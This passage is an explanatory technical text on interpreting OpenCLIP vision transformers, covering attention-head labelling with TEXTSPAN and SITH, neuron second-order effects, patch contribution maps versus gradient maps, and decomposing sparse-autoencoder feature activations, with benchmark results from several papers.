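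The experiments used three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Averaging the contributions of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% for ViT-L/14, from 70.22% to 67.04% for ViT-B/16, and from 77.95% to 76.30% for ViT-H/14. Averaging the contributions of all but the last four attention layers made little difference to accuracy, but averaging those four as well reduced it drastically.

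Because this test replaces each MLP's contribution with its average rather than with zero, an MLP can write a large vector into the class token and still look unimportant, as long as it writes nearly the same vector for every image. So the result means that the MLPs' direct contributions hardly help to tell ImageNet classes apart, though they might still help with distinctions that no ImageNet class depends on. It also suggests subtracting each component's average contribution before explaining why a single photograph scores high on "dog", for the same reason that the lens needs a baseline.

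### Labelling heads with TEXTSPAN

ViT-L/14 has 64 heads in its last four attention layers. One could test each of them against "dog", but it would be more useful to know what each head writes about in general. TEXTSPAN, the algorithm in the 2023 paper, looks for a short list of texts that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output:

1. Run a set of images through the encoder and record the head's contribution to each embedding, a vector of 768 numbers.
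2. Encode a pool of candidate sentences with CLIP's text encoder and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
3. For every sentence, compute the dot product with the head's output on every image, and then the variance of these scores across images.
4. Add the sentence with the highest variance to the list.
5. Remove the direction of that sentence from all the head's outputs and from all the other text vectors.
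6. Repeat from step 3 until the list has the desired length.

Step 3 uses the variance instead of the average because a head that scores high on "outdoors" for every image doesn't distinguish outdoor images from others. Step 5 stops "red", "scarlet" and "crimson" from taking the first three places. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best next sentence each time, which may not produce the best list overall.

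The pool had 3,498 sentences, most of them general image descriptions from ChatGPT. After looking at early results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked for more sentences about properties they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The pool therefore leans towards those properties, and a head that specialises in something missing from the pool will get a misleading label.

These are some of the labels for ViT-L/14. In the papers, layer and head numbers start at 0, so L22.H8 is the ninth head in the second-to-last layer.

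| Head | Label | Two of its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | colours | "A charcoal gray color"; "Image with a red color" |
| L23.H10 | counting | "Image with six subjects"; "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H1 | shapes | "A semicircular arch"; "An oval" |
| L21.H11 | geographical locations | "Picture taken in Cyprus"; "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| L22.H8 | letters | "A photo with the letter V"; "A photo with the letter T" |

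Not every head has such a clear theme. The top texts for L23.H11 include the letters N and J, "A fin" and "Unusual angle". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right texts, or that some heads only make sense in combination. The paper is also inconsistent about the texture head, listing the same five texts under L23.H12 in the main table and L22.H0 in the appendix, so anyone who wants to use that head should rerun the algorithm.

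No head in the published lists is specific to dogs. "An image with dogs" is the top text for both L21.H4 and L22.H4, and it is among the top five for L22.H6, alongside texts about wildlife and birds, and for L21.H2, alongside texts about women, men and babies. In our photograph, information about the dog probably reaches the embedding through several heads, each of which also contributes information about other things.

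As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every head's output with its projection onto that head's texts and averaged out everything else. With 60 texts per head, accuracy was 72.77%, close to the intact model's 75.25%. This is limited support for the labels, because a head in ViT-L/14 can only write in 64 independent directions, and 60 of almost any kind would capture most of its output. Better evidence is that the texts outperformed both common English words and random directions at every list length from 10 to 60.

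The labels also matched what the heads do with images. When Gandelsman and colleagues used only a colour head's output to search for the images most similar to a given one, they got images with similar colours. When they used a counting head to search with a picture of two objects, they got other pictures of two objects.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

If a head's label is right, removing the head should remove the property the label names. The 2023 paper tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP does well when the background fits the bird and badly when it doesn't, so researchers report accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

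Gandelsman and colleagues read through the TEXTSPAN lists, marked all the heads that dealt with geographical or other locations, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. In ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%:

| Bird and background | Intact | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
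| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The pattern fits the explanation, since the two mismatched groups gained a lot and the matched groups hardly changed. However, chance accounts for some of the gain, since removing ten random heads raised worst-group accuracy to 57.7% in the best of five trials. The effect was smaller in the other models. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16, compared with 52.3% in the best random trial. In ViT-H/14, it rose from 37.2% to 43.3%.

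### Later tests of the labels

Labelling a head from its top five texts requires deciding what they have in common. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested how often a single label fits all five. ChatGPT proposed a label for each head, and a text counted as fitting only if three other language models all agreed that it did. All five texts fitted for 32.8% of the heads in the last four layers of the LAION-trained ViT-L/14, compared with 25% in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 16.7% in its ViT-B/32. By this strict standard, most late heads do not have a single clear topic.

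The consistent heads seemed to matter more. When Madasu and colleagues switched them off by setting their attention weights to zero, accuracy fell further than when they switched off the same number of other heads at random. In the most specific test, on photographs labelled by country, switching off the location heads of a ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while switching off heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Larger models lost less accuracy, which suggests that they duplicate more information across heads.

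Their lists also show that a head's label applies only to the trained model it was assigned in. L21.H0 is a colour head in the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 but a location head in OpenAI's, which has the same architecture, so "the colour head of ViT-L/14" is ambiguous without the training run.

Two other groups repeated the Waterbirds test on an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and compared it with methods of their own: Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, and Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*. These are the worst-group accuracies:

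| Source | Intact model | Heads chosen with TEXTSPAN removed | Its own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023 | 47.7% | 72.9% | |
| Yeo and colleagues | 44.5% | 61.8% | 74.6% |
| Gentile and colleagues | 47.9% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

The improvement replicates, but its size varies by about 8 points. The choice of heads may explain this, because a person has to decide from texts such as "Serene waterfront scene" whether a head is about location, and different people will decide differently. Gentile and colleagues also set the heads to zero instead of to their average, but this probably isn't the reason, since Yeo and colleagues found no difference between the two in their own method.

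Yeo and colleagues avoid that decision by comparing CLIP's mistakes with its correct answers. They take the birds on mismatched backgrounds and apply the logit lens to each head's contribution to measure how far it favours the right class over the wrong one. They label heads that weigh more in the mistakes as background heads and those that weigh more in the correct answers as bird heads. The method then averages out the background heads and strengthens directions in the bird heads that separate the two classes. The strengthening contributed more to their 74.6% than the removal did, so the result isn't evidence that they picked better heads to remove.

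They also looked for the heads that help CLIP name the background itself, and found a different head from the one that causes the mistakes. Removing this head hurt CLIP's ability to recognise land and water much more than removing the other one did. They conclude that the head that causes the mistakes encodes the association between bird and background. A TEXTSPAN list can't distinguish the two heads, because both would produce texts about habitats. This may also explain why removing heads by their labels lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 62.5% on CounterAnimal, a test of background bias with 45 animal classes.

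Gentile and colleagues object that a label for a whole head is too coarse and depends on the images used to compute it. Their method, SITH, needs no images. It uses singular value decomposition to split the head's matrix Wₕ into 64 pairs of directions. For each pair, the head measures how far a token extends along one direction and writes a proportional amount along the other. SITH projects each writing direction into the joint space with P and describes it as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary. It favors concepts that resemble those already chosen, to keep the description coherent.

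SITH's published examples agree well with TEXTSPAN's. TEXTSPAN's texts for L22.H7 are about the seasons, and SITH describes that head's strongest direction with "late december" and "winterwear". For L20.H4, TEXTSPAN's texts are about pairs and trios of subjects, and SITH describes the strongest direction with "two girls" and "comedy duos". TEXTSPAN uses the heads' outputs on images while SITH uses only the weights, so their agreement is decent evidence that the labels describe the heads, even if the examples are selected.

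SITH's finer resolution could help with the photograph of the dog on the beach. One direction of L21.H11, the geographical head in the table above, is described by "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "southern california". In principle, one could remove this direction without affecting the head's direction for the Arizona desert. On Waterbirds, removing single directions instead of whole heads added another 2.6 points. However, the weights only show what a head can write. Whether L21.H11 writes "ocean beach" for our photograph depends on the tokens it attends to and what they contain.

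A gain in accuracy after removing a head is fairly weak evidence for the head's label, because some heads harm performance on some tasks. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the heads of a ViT-B model one at a time, without using any labels, and found that removing a single head could raise average recall in image-text retrieval by up to 1.2%. The country test by Madasu and colleagues is more convincing because it checks for a specific predicted loss.

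Other methods also seem to produce labels of this kind. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues likewise found late heads that read letters. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents Head Pursuit, the same group's related method for models that generate text. Head Pursuit describes heads with words from the model's own vocabulary, so it doesn't need a pool of sentences.

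### What the heads pass on

The formula for the attention step shows why a late head may only pass on what an earlier layer computed. What a head writes along "dog" is a weighted sum over tokens, where each token's contribution before weighting is a fixed linear function of the normalised vector LN(zᵢ). A head can therefore add up evidence for fur, ears and a snout, but it can't apply a rule such as "only if all three occur together" except through its attention weights. If CLIP uses such a rule, an earlier layer has probably applied it already.

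The MLPs are the obvious place to look for visual features because their neurons are non-linear. They also add to the patch tokens, which the late attention heads take as input. Gandelsman et al. (2024) call a neuron's contribution to the output through these heads its second-order effect.

Let pᵢ be the neuron's activation on token i, and w the fixed vector that it writes, so that it adds pᵢ · w to that token. A later head h picks this up with weight αₕᵢ and multiplies it by Wₕ. Leaving out the normalisations, the neuron's second-order effect on the embedding is

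φ = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ · αₕᵢ · (P · Wₕ · w)

where h runs over all heads in later layers. The vector in brackets doesn't depend on the image, so one can compute in advance what a neuron writes to the output through a given head. The image only determines how much of it arrives. The paper deals with layer normalisation as before, by fixing the scale of each normalisation on the route at its value for the image.

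The more usual way to study a neuron is to measure its whole indirect effect, by mean-ablating it and letting the rest of the model run. But CLIP is redundant: many neurons carry the same concept, and later layers can make up for a loss. On OpenAI's ViT-B/32, Gandelsman and colleagues compared both methods for all the neurons of layer 9:

| | Indirect effect | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy after mean-ablation | 52.3% | 29.6% |
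| Variance along a single direction | 11.0% | 48.2% |

The second-order effects are larger and simpler, so they are easier to describe. Without the information from these neurons, the model scores 52.3%. The 29.6% comes from averaging the second-order effects at the output, after the later layers have run and can no longer compensate. It shows how much information travels along this route in the intact model, but overstates how much the model would lose if the neurons stopped working.

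Each neuron has a large effect on fewer than 2% of images, and replacing its effect with the average on all the others barely changes accuracy. The effect also stays close to one direction in the joint space. Replacing every neuron's effect with a multiple of its main direction, plus a constant, barely reduced accuracy, even though that direction explains only about half of the variance.

The 2024 paper writes such a direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, chosen from either common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top words include "snowy" and "frost". Neuron 2914 gets "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affects most do show both cars and boats.

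So a single neuron is usually not a single feature. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to test their descriptions. To make CLIP mistake one class for another, they found neurons that favour the wrong class, collected unrelated words from those neurons' descriptions, and prompted an image generator with those words and the right class. Of 100 pictures intended to make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, an average of 22.7 succeeded, compared with 0.3 using words from randomly chosen neurons and 6.3 using words from indirect effects. The success rates for the other four pairs of classes were only 5.3 to 8.0 per 100, but they were still higher than those of all the alternatives. Since the descriptions predict mistakes in new images, they must capture something real about the neurons.

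To use second-order effects on the photograph of the dog, one would look for neurons whose direction is close to "dog" and whose effect on this image is large. Typically, only a few dozen neurons in a layer would count as active. On the paper's example images, between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9 did. Their activations on the patches also show where they respond, and maps of these activations cover more of the object than maps of the heads' direct contributions.

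In the larger ViT-L/14, removing second-order effects reduced accuracy by less, and the drop was spread over more layers, so there is no equally narrow band of layers to search.

The method also leaves out some of a neuron's effects. It measures what the neuron adds to the content that later heads move, but ignores how the neuron changes those heads' attention weights. For example, one neuron might mark the dog's patches so that a late head attends to them, while another writes the dog content that the head moves. The head's output depends on both neurons, but the method credits only the second. The formula also excludes paths through later MLPs, where one neuron's output helps to activate another.

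## Finding which image patches supply the feature

The sum of a patch's contributions over all the heads shows how much "dog" the patch supplies, and a map drawn over the photograph can show these amounts.

A map of the contributions shows how much of "dog" the class token received from each patch. Applying the lens to every patch token, as if it were the class token, seems simpler, but the resulting map shows which patch tokens contain "dog". In CLIP the two maps differ so much that using the wrong one can place the dog in the background.

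### Reading each patch token

With zₖᵢ for the token of patch i after layer k, the patch-level lens is

rₖᵢ = P · LN(zₖᵢ)

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), a post written with Neel Nanda, Sonia Joseph tried this on a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. The model was a plain classifier, not CLIP, so its output layer replaced P. Joseph drew each patch's top class as an emoji. On a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat gave "cat" and those on the toilet gave "toilet". This is surprising because the model was trained to predict only one class per image.

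In a layer-by-layer reading of one image, the animal came out as a dog just before block 9 and as a cat just before block 10. Joseph takes this to mean that the network detects "animal" first and "cat" only later. That is plausible, but the list of classes may have contributed to the dog label. More than a hundred of the thousand ImageNet classes are dog breeds and only a handful are domestic cats, so a token that contains little more than "furry animal" will probably be labeled as some breed of dog.

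Other readings also depend on the list of classes. The centre of a green apple was labelled a bagel, and a group of children was labelled "abaya", from a list with no class for ordinary children. Even with a good list, a patch can have several correct labels. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch could correctly be labelled "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

The early layers gave poor readings. When a commenter remarked on this, Joseph replied that the layers may not share coordinates and that the results may be misleading until someone checks them with a tuned lens.

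The post shows a few images and gives no error rate. Vilas and colleagues counted the tokens that gave the correct class in similar classifiers, and many were in the background. A patch token can therefore be readable without reliably indicating what its own patch shows.

### The same readout in CLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that the gradient of CLIP's score with respect to the final patch tokens is zero, because CLIP discards those tokens. Even a perfect readout of the tokens therefore couldn't show what CLIP used, although it might still show where a dog is in the image.

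In practice it does not do that well either. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, compared several readouts on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have drawn a box around each object. They used three measures:

- Region accuracy. Average the vectors of all patches whose centres lie in an object's box, and compare the result with the text for every category. The score is the percentage of boxes for which the correct category has the highest cosine similarity.
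- Pointing accuracy. Compare every patch in the image with the text for the correct category. The score is the percentage of objects for which the best-matching patch lies inside the box.
- In-out gap. Take the average match with the correct category inside the box and subtract the average match outside it. A map that highlights the object has a positive gap.

The boxes come from the annotations, so region accuracy tests only whether the vectors identify an object that an annotator has already found. COCO has 80 categories, so random guessing would be right a little over 1% of the time. The paper gives no chance level for pointing, which would depend on how much of the image the boxes cover.

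| What is read out | ViT-B/16: region | pointing | gap | ViT-L/14: region | pointing | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3% | 19.9% | −0.042 | 8.7% | 14.0% | −0.048 |
| Contributions, fourth-last layer | 7.9% | 38.4% | 0.021 | 35.8% | 60.8% | 0.188 |
| Contributions, third-last layer | 25.5% | 60.9% | 0.132 | 32.9% | 60.9% | 0.180 |
| Contributions, second-last layer | 37.0% | 62.7% | 0.215 | 42.8% | 64.9% | 0.257 |
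| Contributions, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% | 0.275 | 47.1% | 68.9% | 0.287 |

The final patch tokens have a negative gap in both models, so on average the patches outside the dog's box match "dog" better than those inside it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem in CLIP. The last layer's contributions, however, point to the right object about two times in three.

In ViT-B/16, the fourth-last layer's contributions point into the box almost twice as often as the final patch tokens do, but they identify the category less often. The heads at that depth seem to draw on roughly the right place before their output matches the right word.

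### Where the readout gets worse

To find out why the final patch tokens do so badly, Liu and colleagues took the last block of the encoder apart. They read out the patch tokens before and after each step, and the output of each step on its own. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Stage of the last block | Region | Pointing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch token entering the block | 5.2% | 15.7% | −0.013 |
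| Attention output alone | 35.7% | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| Token plus attention output | 15.1% | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| MLP output alone | 0.4% | 26.2% | 0.002 |
| Token leaving the block | 11.3% | 19.9% | −0.042 |

The attention output is quite readable on its own. Most of the loss occurs when the encoder adds it to the patch's residual stream, before the MLP runs. Replacing the MLP's output at every patch with its average over all patches removes whatever the MLP adds to one patch and not another, but this hardly changed region accuracy (10.6%). ViT-L/14 follows the same pattern, with a drop from 37.9% to 9.9% at the addition.

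Training probably explains this. The matrices of the last attention step have to write into the class token in a form that P can decode, and the same matrices write into the patch tokens, so P can decode their output there too. The rest of a patch's residual stream only has to supply later attention steps, which convert it with their own matrices, so nothing in the training requires P to be able to decode it. The information about the dog is still present after the addition, but it is obscured by a larger vector that P was never trained to decode.

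This can't be the whole explanation, because Joseph's classifier also learned from the class token alone, yet its patch tokens can be read well. The photographs may explain part of the difference, since an ImageNet picture usually has one main object and a COCO scene has several, many of them small. Nobody seems to have run the same test on both kinds of model.

The text directions themselves are another suspect. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PCLM*, applied CLIP's own final normalisation and P to the patch tokens after block 9 of the 12 blocks in ViT-B/16, which is exactly the patch-level lens. But they compared the results with other images instead of with texts. For each category they took five example photographs with the object outlined, averaged the readouts of the patches on the object to get a vector f, and averaged those of the other patches to get a vector b. The score of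 a patch with readout r, scaled to length 1, is then

r · (f − b)

With this score, the patch-level lens locates objects well. On the Pascal VOC photographs it reached an average precision of 73%, a measure of how consistently the object's pixels rank above the rest. P therefore preserves the object's location, at least at block 9. In a version of the method for small objects, which uses enlarged crops, subtracting b raised average precision from 36.2% to 64.0%. Like the class token, the patches evidently have a large common component that carries little information about the object.

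The comparison with TraceCLIP is loose, because the two experiments differ in layer, data and measure, and Ye and colleagues chose block 9 using labelled images. It still shows that a poor match with the word "dog" is weak evidence that a patch token contains no dog.

### Drawing a contribution map

A contribution map avoids the problem of reading a patch's whole residual stream, because it includes only what the heads write into the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues compute it from the same terms as the contributions of heads:

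1. Run the image through the encoder and save, for every layer and head, the class token's attention weight on each patch and the normalised patch token. Save the spread σ of the final class token as well.
2. For each patch i, add up its terms over all layers and heads, including the final scaling and P. The result is a vector cᵢ in the joint space.
3. Compute the dot product t · cᵢ with the text embedding t for "An image of a dog."
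4. Do the same for many other texts, and subtract the average of their maps. The 2023 paper uses the descriptions of all the ImageNet classes.
5. Arrange the values on the patch grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

Step 3 needs the dot product because cosine similarity ignores the length of cᵢ, so a patch that adds almost nothing to the embedding could look as important as one that adds a lot. Before the subtraction in step 4, all the patch values add up to the part of the "dog" score that the attention steps took from the image.

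A small remainder comes from the class token attending to itself, so it belongs to no patch. Replacing that remainder with its average lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L/14 only from 75.25% to 74.38%, so leaving it off the map does little harm.

Subtracting the map for "cat" from the map for "dog" shows which patches contribute more to one than the other, which is often more useful than either map alone. Maps can also be made for individual heads. In one published example, L22.H13 writes strongly along the direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France", and this contribution comes from the patches on the Eiffel Tower. Such a map provides a check on a head's label that a list of texts can't.

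### How well the maps match objects

The main evidence for contribution maps comes from segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. Gandelsman and colleagues thresholded their maps to make masks and compared these with the outlines of objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) and *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) later reported results for the same method on the same benchmark. In the table, mIoU is the average of a ratio, the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision (mAP) scores how the maps rank the pixels and needs no threshold.

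| Map | Reported by | Pixels correct | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Gandelsman and colleagues | 75.2% | 54.5% | 81.6% |
| Contributions | Bousselham and colleagues | 73.0% | 40.3% | 81.4% |
| Contributions | Kazmierczak and colleagues | 76.8% | 57.1% | 82.9% |
| Raw attention weights | all three | 65.7% | 43.8% | 76.1% |

The three runs agree closely on mAP but differ by 17 points on mIoU, most likely because the maps rank the pixels similarly and the papers used different thresholds. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer for each patch therefore has to choose the threshold carefully, since a fixed one (Bousselham and colleagues used 0.5 for every method) can make a decent map look poor.

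Raw attention weights reach an mAP of 76% even though they don't depend on the text. Most of these photographs have one main object, so a map that marks whatever stands out will score fairly well. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that the maps find objects than that they find the object named in the text.

Scenes with many kinds of object are a harder test. Averaged over five such datasets, masks from the last layer's contributions in ViT-B/16 reached an mIoU of 25.6%, against 11.9% for the final patch tokens. That supports the COCO results. But Liu and colleagues also report 26.3% for the last layer's value vectors, which are each patch's input to the heads before attention weighting. On the COCO boxes, the value vectors had done about as badly as the final patch tokens, with a region accuracy of 8.4%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the two experiments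 normalised the vectors differently. Until this is resolved, the COCO boxes remain the main evidence that the class token's attention selects the useful evidence.

The full TraceCLIP method reaches 39.8% on the same five datasets. It uses the contributions to estimate the boundaries between objects, then averages each patch's value vector with those of similar patches on the same side of the boundary. This gives cleaner masks, but CLIP doesn't use the averaged vectors to compute its embedding. The rougher contribution map is therefore better for explaining why CLIP gave a photograph a high "dog" score.

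### Small objects

ViT-B/16 divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. A dog that fills 5% of the image covers about ten patches, and one that fills 1% covers about two. To cover small objects with more patches, Ye and colleagues cut the image into nine overlapping windows, enlarged each to full size, encoded them separately and averaged the nine maps where they overlapped. For VOC objects that fill less than 5% of the image, average precision rose from 44.3% to 64.0%.

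Encoding each window separately works for finding a small dog, but it doesn't show which patches supplied the dog feature in CLIP's embedding of the whole photograph. The dog appears larger in a window and has different surroundings, so CLIP might recognise it easily there and miss it in the full picture.

### Patches that store information from elsewhere

In vision transformers, some patch tokens become much longer vectors than the rest. Kazmierczak and colleagues call these tokens pseudo-registers and credit Darcet and colleagues (2024) with describing them. The tokens tend to store information about the whole image, and their positions have little to do with what the patches show. Joseph listed how CLIP computes this global information from local patches as an open problem.

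These tokens can make a contribution map highlight the wrong part of the image. If the token for a patch of empty sky stores information about the whole image, and a late head reads "dog" from it, the map highlights the sky. The map correctly identifies the token that supplied "dog", but the dog is elsewhere in the image. Step 4 of the recipe removes such a patch only if it scores about equally high for every text, so it doesn't help when the token contains "dog" on this particular photograph.

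Kazmierczak and colleagues remove these artefacts with a median filter, which replaces each patch's value with the median of the three-by-three block around it. The filter removes isolated spikes, but it also removes small objects, because at least five of the nine patches in a block must have high values for the median to be high. The dog that covers two patches would vanish. For small objects, it is safer to check the length of the highlighted token and the maps for a few unrelated texts. An unusually long token that also stands out for "beach" and "photograph" is probably an artefact.

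Ordinary patches next to the dog can cause a similar error, since attention in earlier layers has mixed their tokens with the dog's. Other patches contribute to "dog" because of what they show, such as a lead lying on the sand. A map of the same scene, with the lead but without the dog, would help distinguish these cases. If the lead's patches still contribute to "dog", the lead is providing context.

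### Maps of things that are not in the picture

Context can also raise the score of something that isn't in the photograph. To test this, Kazmierczak and colleagues chose a class, such as kit foxes, and one of its parts, such as the tail. They then compared CLIP's scores for the name of the part on three sets of images: the class with the part visible, the class with the part out of view, and another class that lacks the part.

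| Dataset | Part visible | Part not visible | Other class | Hidden part scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (animals, objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% of cases |
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% of cases |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% of cases |

The scores drop clearly for the other class but hardly change when the part is out of view. CLIP seems to respond to "tail" because it has recognised a fox. The paper acknowledges that the test is flawed because pictures with a part out of view are more often close-ups, which may raise their scores for other reasons. Even so, a high score for a part is poor evidence that the part is visible.

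The map for a hidden tail can look as vivid as the map for a visible one, because every map has a highest value somewhere and many plotting programs stretch each map to fill the whole colour scale. The usual benchmarks don't expose this problem. Bousselham et al. and Ye et al. test only classes that appear in the image. The report therefore has to include the score itself, along with typical scores for images that lack the feature.

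Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to separate evidence from the object and evidence from its context, in a method they call CHILI. After the median filter, they compare each head's contribution maps with the true outlines of concepts on a set of annotated images, and give the head a weight

w = average of (1 − exp(−a · IoU))

where IoU is the overlap between the outline and the above-average part of the head's map, and a is a constant. A head whose maps usually cover the named concept gets a weight closer to 1. CHILI then counts the share w of the head's contribution as "object" and the rest as "context".

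Keeping only the object share improved the ImageNet masks from an mIoU of 57.1% to 60.2%. It helped much less with the original problem of telling images with a visible part from images without it, which CHILI still could not do reliably. Its ROC-AUC values on the three datasets were 0.60, 0.59 and 0.53, compared with 0.50, 0.55 and 0.49 for the undivided score and 0.5 for chance. One reason may be that the weight is set for each head, not each patch. If a head usually responds to tails but on this image writes "tail" from the fox's back, CHILI still counts most of that contribution as object.

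### Gradient maps

Many published heat maps of CLIP use gradients instead of contributions. A gradient measures how much the score would change if an internal quantity changed slightly, not how much that quantity added to the score.

The difference is easiest to see for one head that writes into the class token, with nothing non-linear after it. Write αᵢ for its attention weight on patch i and gᵢ for the amount of "dog" that the patch supplies per unit of attention. The patch contributes αᵢ · gᵢ, while the gradient of the score with respect to αᵢ is just gᵢ. With some invented numbers:

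| Patch | Attention weight | "Dog" per unit of attention (gradient) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Sand next to the dog | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The gradient map highlights the face, where extra attention would add the most "dog" to the head's output. The contribution map highlights the sand because the head got more "dog" from the sand than from the face in this photograph. Both maps are correct, but only the contribution map shows why the feature is firing. The gradient map may well outline the dog better, because it doesn't depend on how much attention the head gave each patch.

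LeGrad uses gradients of this kind. At each layer, it averages all the tokens, scores the average against the text, and takes the gradient of that score with respect to every attention weight in the layer. It sets negative gradients to zero, averages the gradients over heads and receiving tokens, and then averages the resulting maps over layers. Patches that count against "dog" therefore don't appear, whereas a contribution map gives them negative values.

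Grad-ECLIP is closer to a contribution map. It scales the components of each patch's value vector by the gradient of the image-text score, then multiplies the result by an attention weight for that patch. Zhao and colleagues found CLIP's actual attention weights too sparse to give good maps, so they use a loosened version that spreads the weight over more patches. As a result, the map covers more of the dog, including patches that contributed almost nothing to the class token.

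They also object to methods that compare each patch's vector with the text, because the highlighted features may not contribute to the prediction. This objection is sound for the patch-level lens but much weaker for contribution maps, whose values are parts of the score.

In the LeGrad paper's own comparison, LeGrad segments ImageNet images better than contribution maps do, with an mIoU of 58.7% against 40.3%. The gap is wider on OpenImagesV7, which has thousands of categories, at 48.4% against 9.4% for ViT-B/16. The fixed threshold probably accounts for some of the difference, since the two methods had similar mAP on ImageNet (82.5% and 81.4%).

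Bousselham and colleagues also covered up parts of each image in the order each map ranked them and measured how fast the model's accuracy fell. LeGrad and the contribution maps performed about equally well when the highest-ranked regions were covered first, and LeGrad was only slightly better when the lowest-ranked regions were covered first. So although LeGrad's outlines were much better, it was barely better at finding the regions the model's answer depended on.

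## Tracing a learned feature instead of a word

Contribution maps, lens readouts and head labels all start from a text. Daujotas's features come from images, and many have no good name. One might fire on animals standing against a flat, bright horizon, like the dog in our photograph. No short sentence captures that, but the autoencoder provides a direction for it, and most of the earlier methods can use that direction in place of a text.

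### Splitting a feature's activation

Take an autoencoder trained, like Daujotas's, on CLIP's final embedding v. For each feature j it has an encoder vector wⱼ and a bias bⱼ, and it computes

uⱼ = wⱼ · v + bⱼ

aⱼ = max(0, uⱼ)

The first number is the pre-activation and the second is the activation, so the feature fires when uⱼ is above zero. Many autoencoders first subtract a learned vector from v, but this only changes bⱼ.

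The pre-activation is a dot product with v, just like a text score before the division by lengths. The embedding is the sum of what the heads, MLPs and starting vector contribute, plus the normalisation constant. With cₘ for these terms,

uⱼ = Σₘ wⱼ · cₘ + bⱼ

Adding up the terms for one head or one patch gives its share of the pre-activation. The patch shares form a contribution map computed without text. As with text scores, the split holds the final normalisation fixed. If the autoencoder takes embeddings scaled to length 1, each cₘ has to be divided by the length of v.

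The autoencoder also has a decoder vector dⱼ for each feature, which it adds to its reconstruction of v in proportion to aⱼ. After training, wⱼ and dⱼ can point in different directions, and only wⱼ determines whether the feature fires. Comparing dⱼ with texts may help name the feature, but it can't show why the feature fires.

The table gives invented values for the horizon feature.

| Term | Our photograph | Average over many photographs | Difference |
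|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| Head B, layer 22 | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Head C, layer 23 | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| All other heads | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| MLPs, starting vector, normalisation constant | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| Autoencoder's bias | −1.80 | −1.80 | 0.00 |
| Pre-activation | 0.40 | −0.32 | +0.72 |

Head B has the second-largest term of any head, but it writes almost as much on every other photograph, so it doesn't explain why the feature fires on this one. Head A accounts for 0.50 of the 0.72 difference. Splitting head A's term of 0.70 by patch would show whether it comes from the dog or the skyline.

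### The bias, the threshold and top-k

No part of CLIP produced the −1.80, and there is no principled way to divide it among the heads. Comparing the photograph with a baseline, as in the last column, cancels it, but the explanation then depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were other beach photographs, a head that adds information about the sea would drop out of the explanation.

The threshold makes the activation non-additive. If head A's term fell to its average, the pre-activation would be −0.10 and the activation would fall from 0.40 to 0. If only head C's term fell to its average, the activation would drop by 0.25, so the two losses sum to 0.65, more than the whole activation. It is therefore better to report each term's share of the pre-activation, and to say separately which terms would turn the feature off if they fell to their averages. Some autoencoders have a learned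 threshold above zero. With a threshold of 0.3, the drop in head C's term would also turn the feature off, because the pre-activation would be only 0.15.

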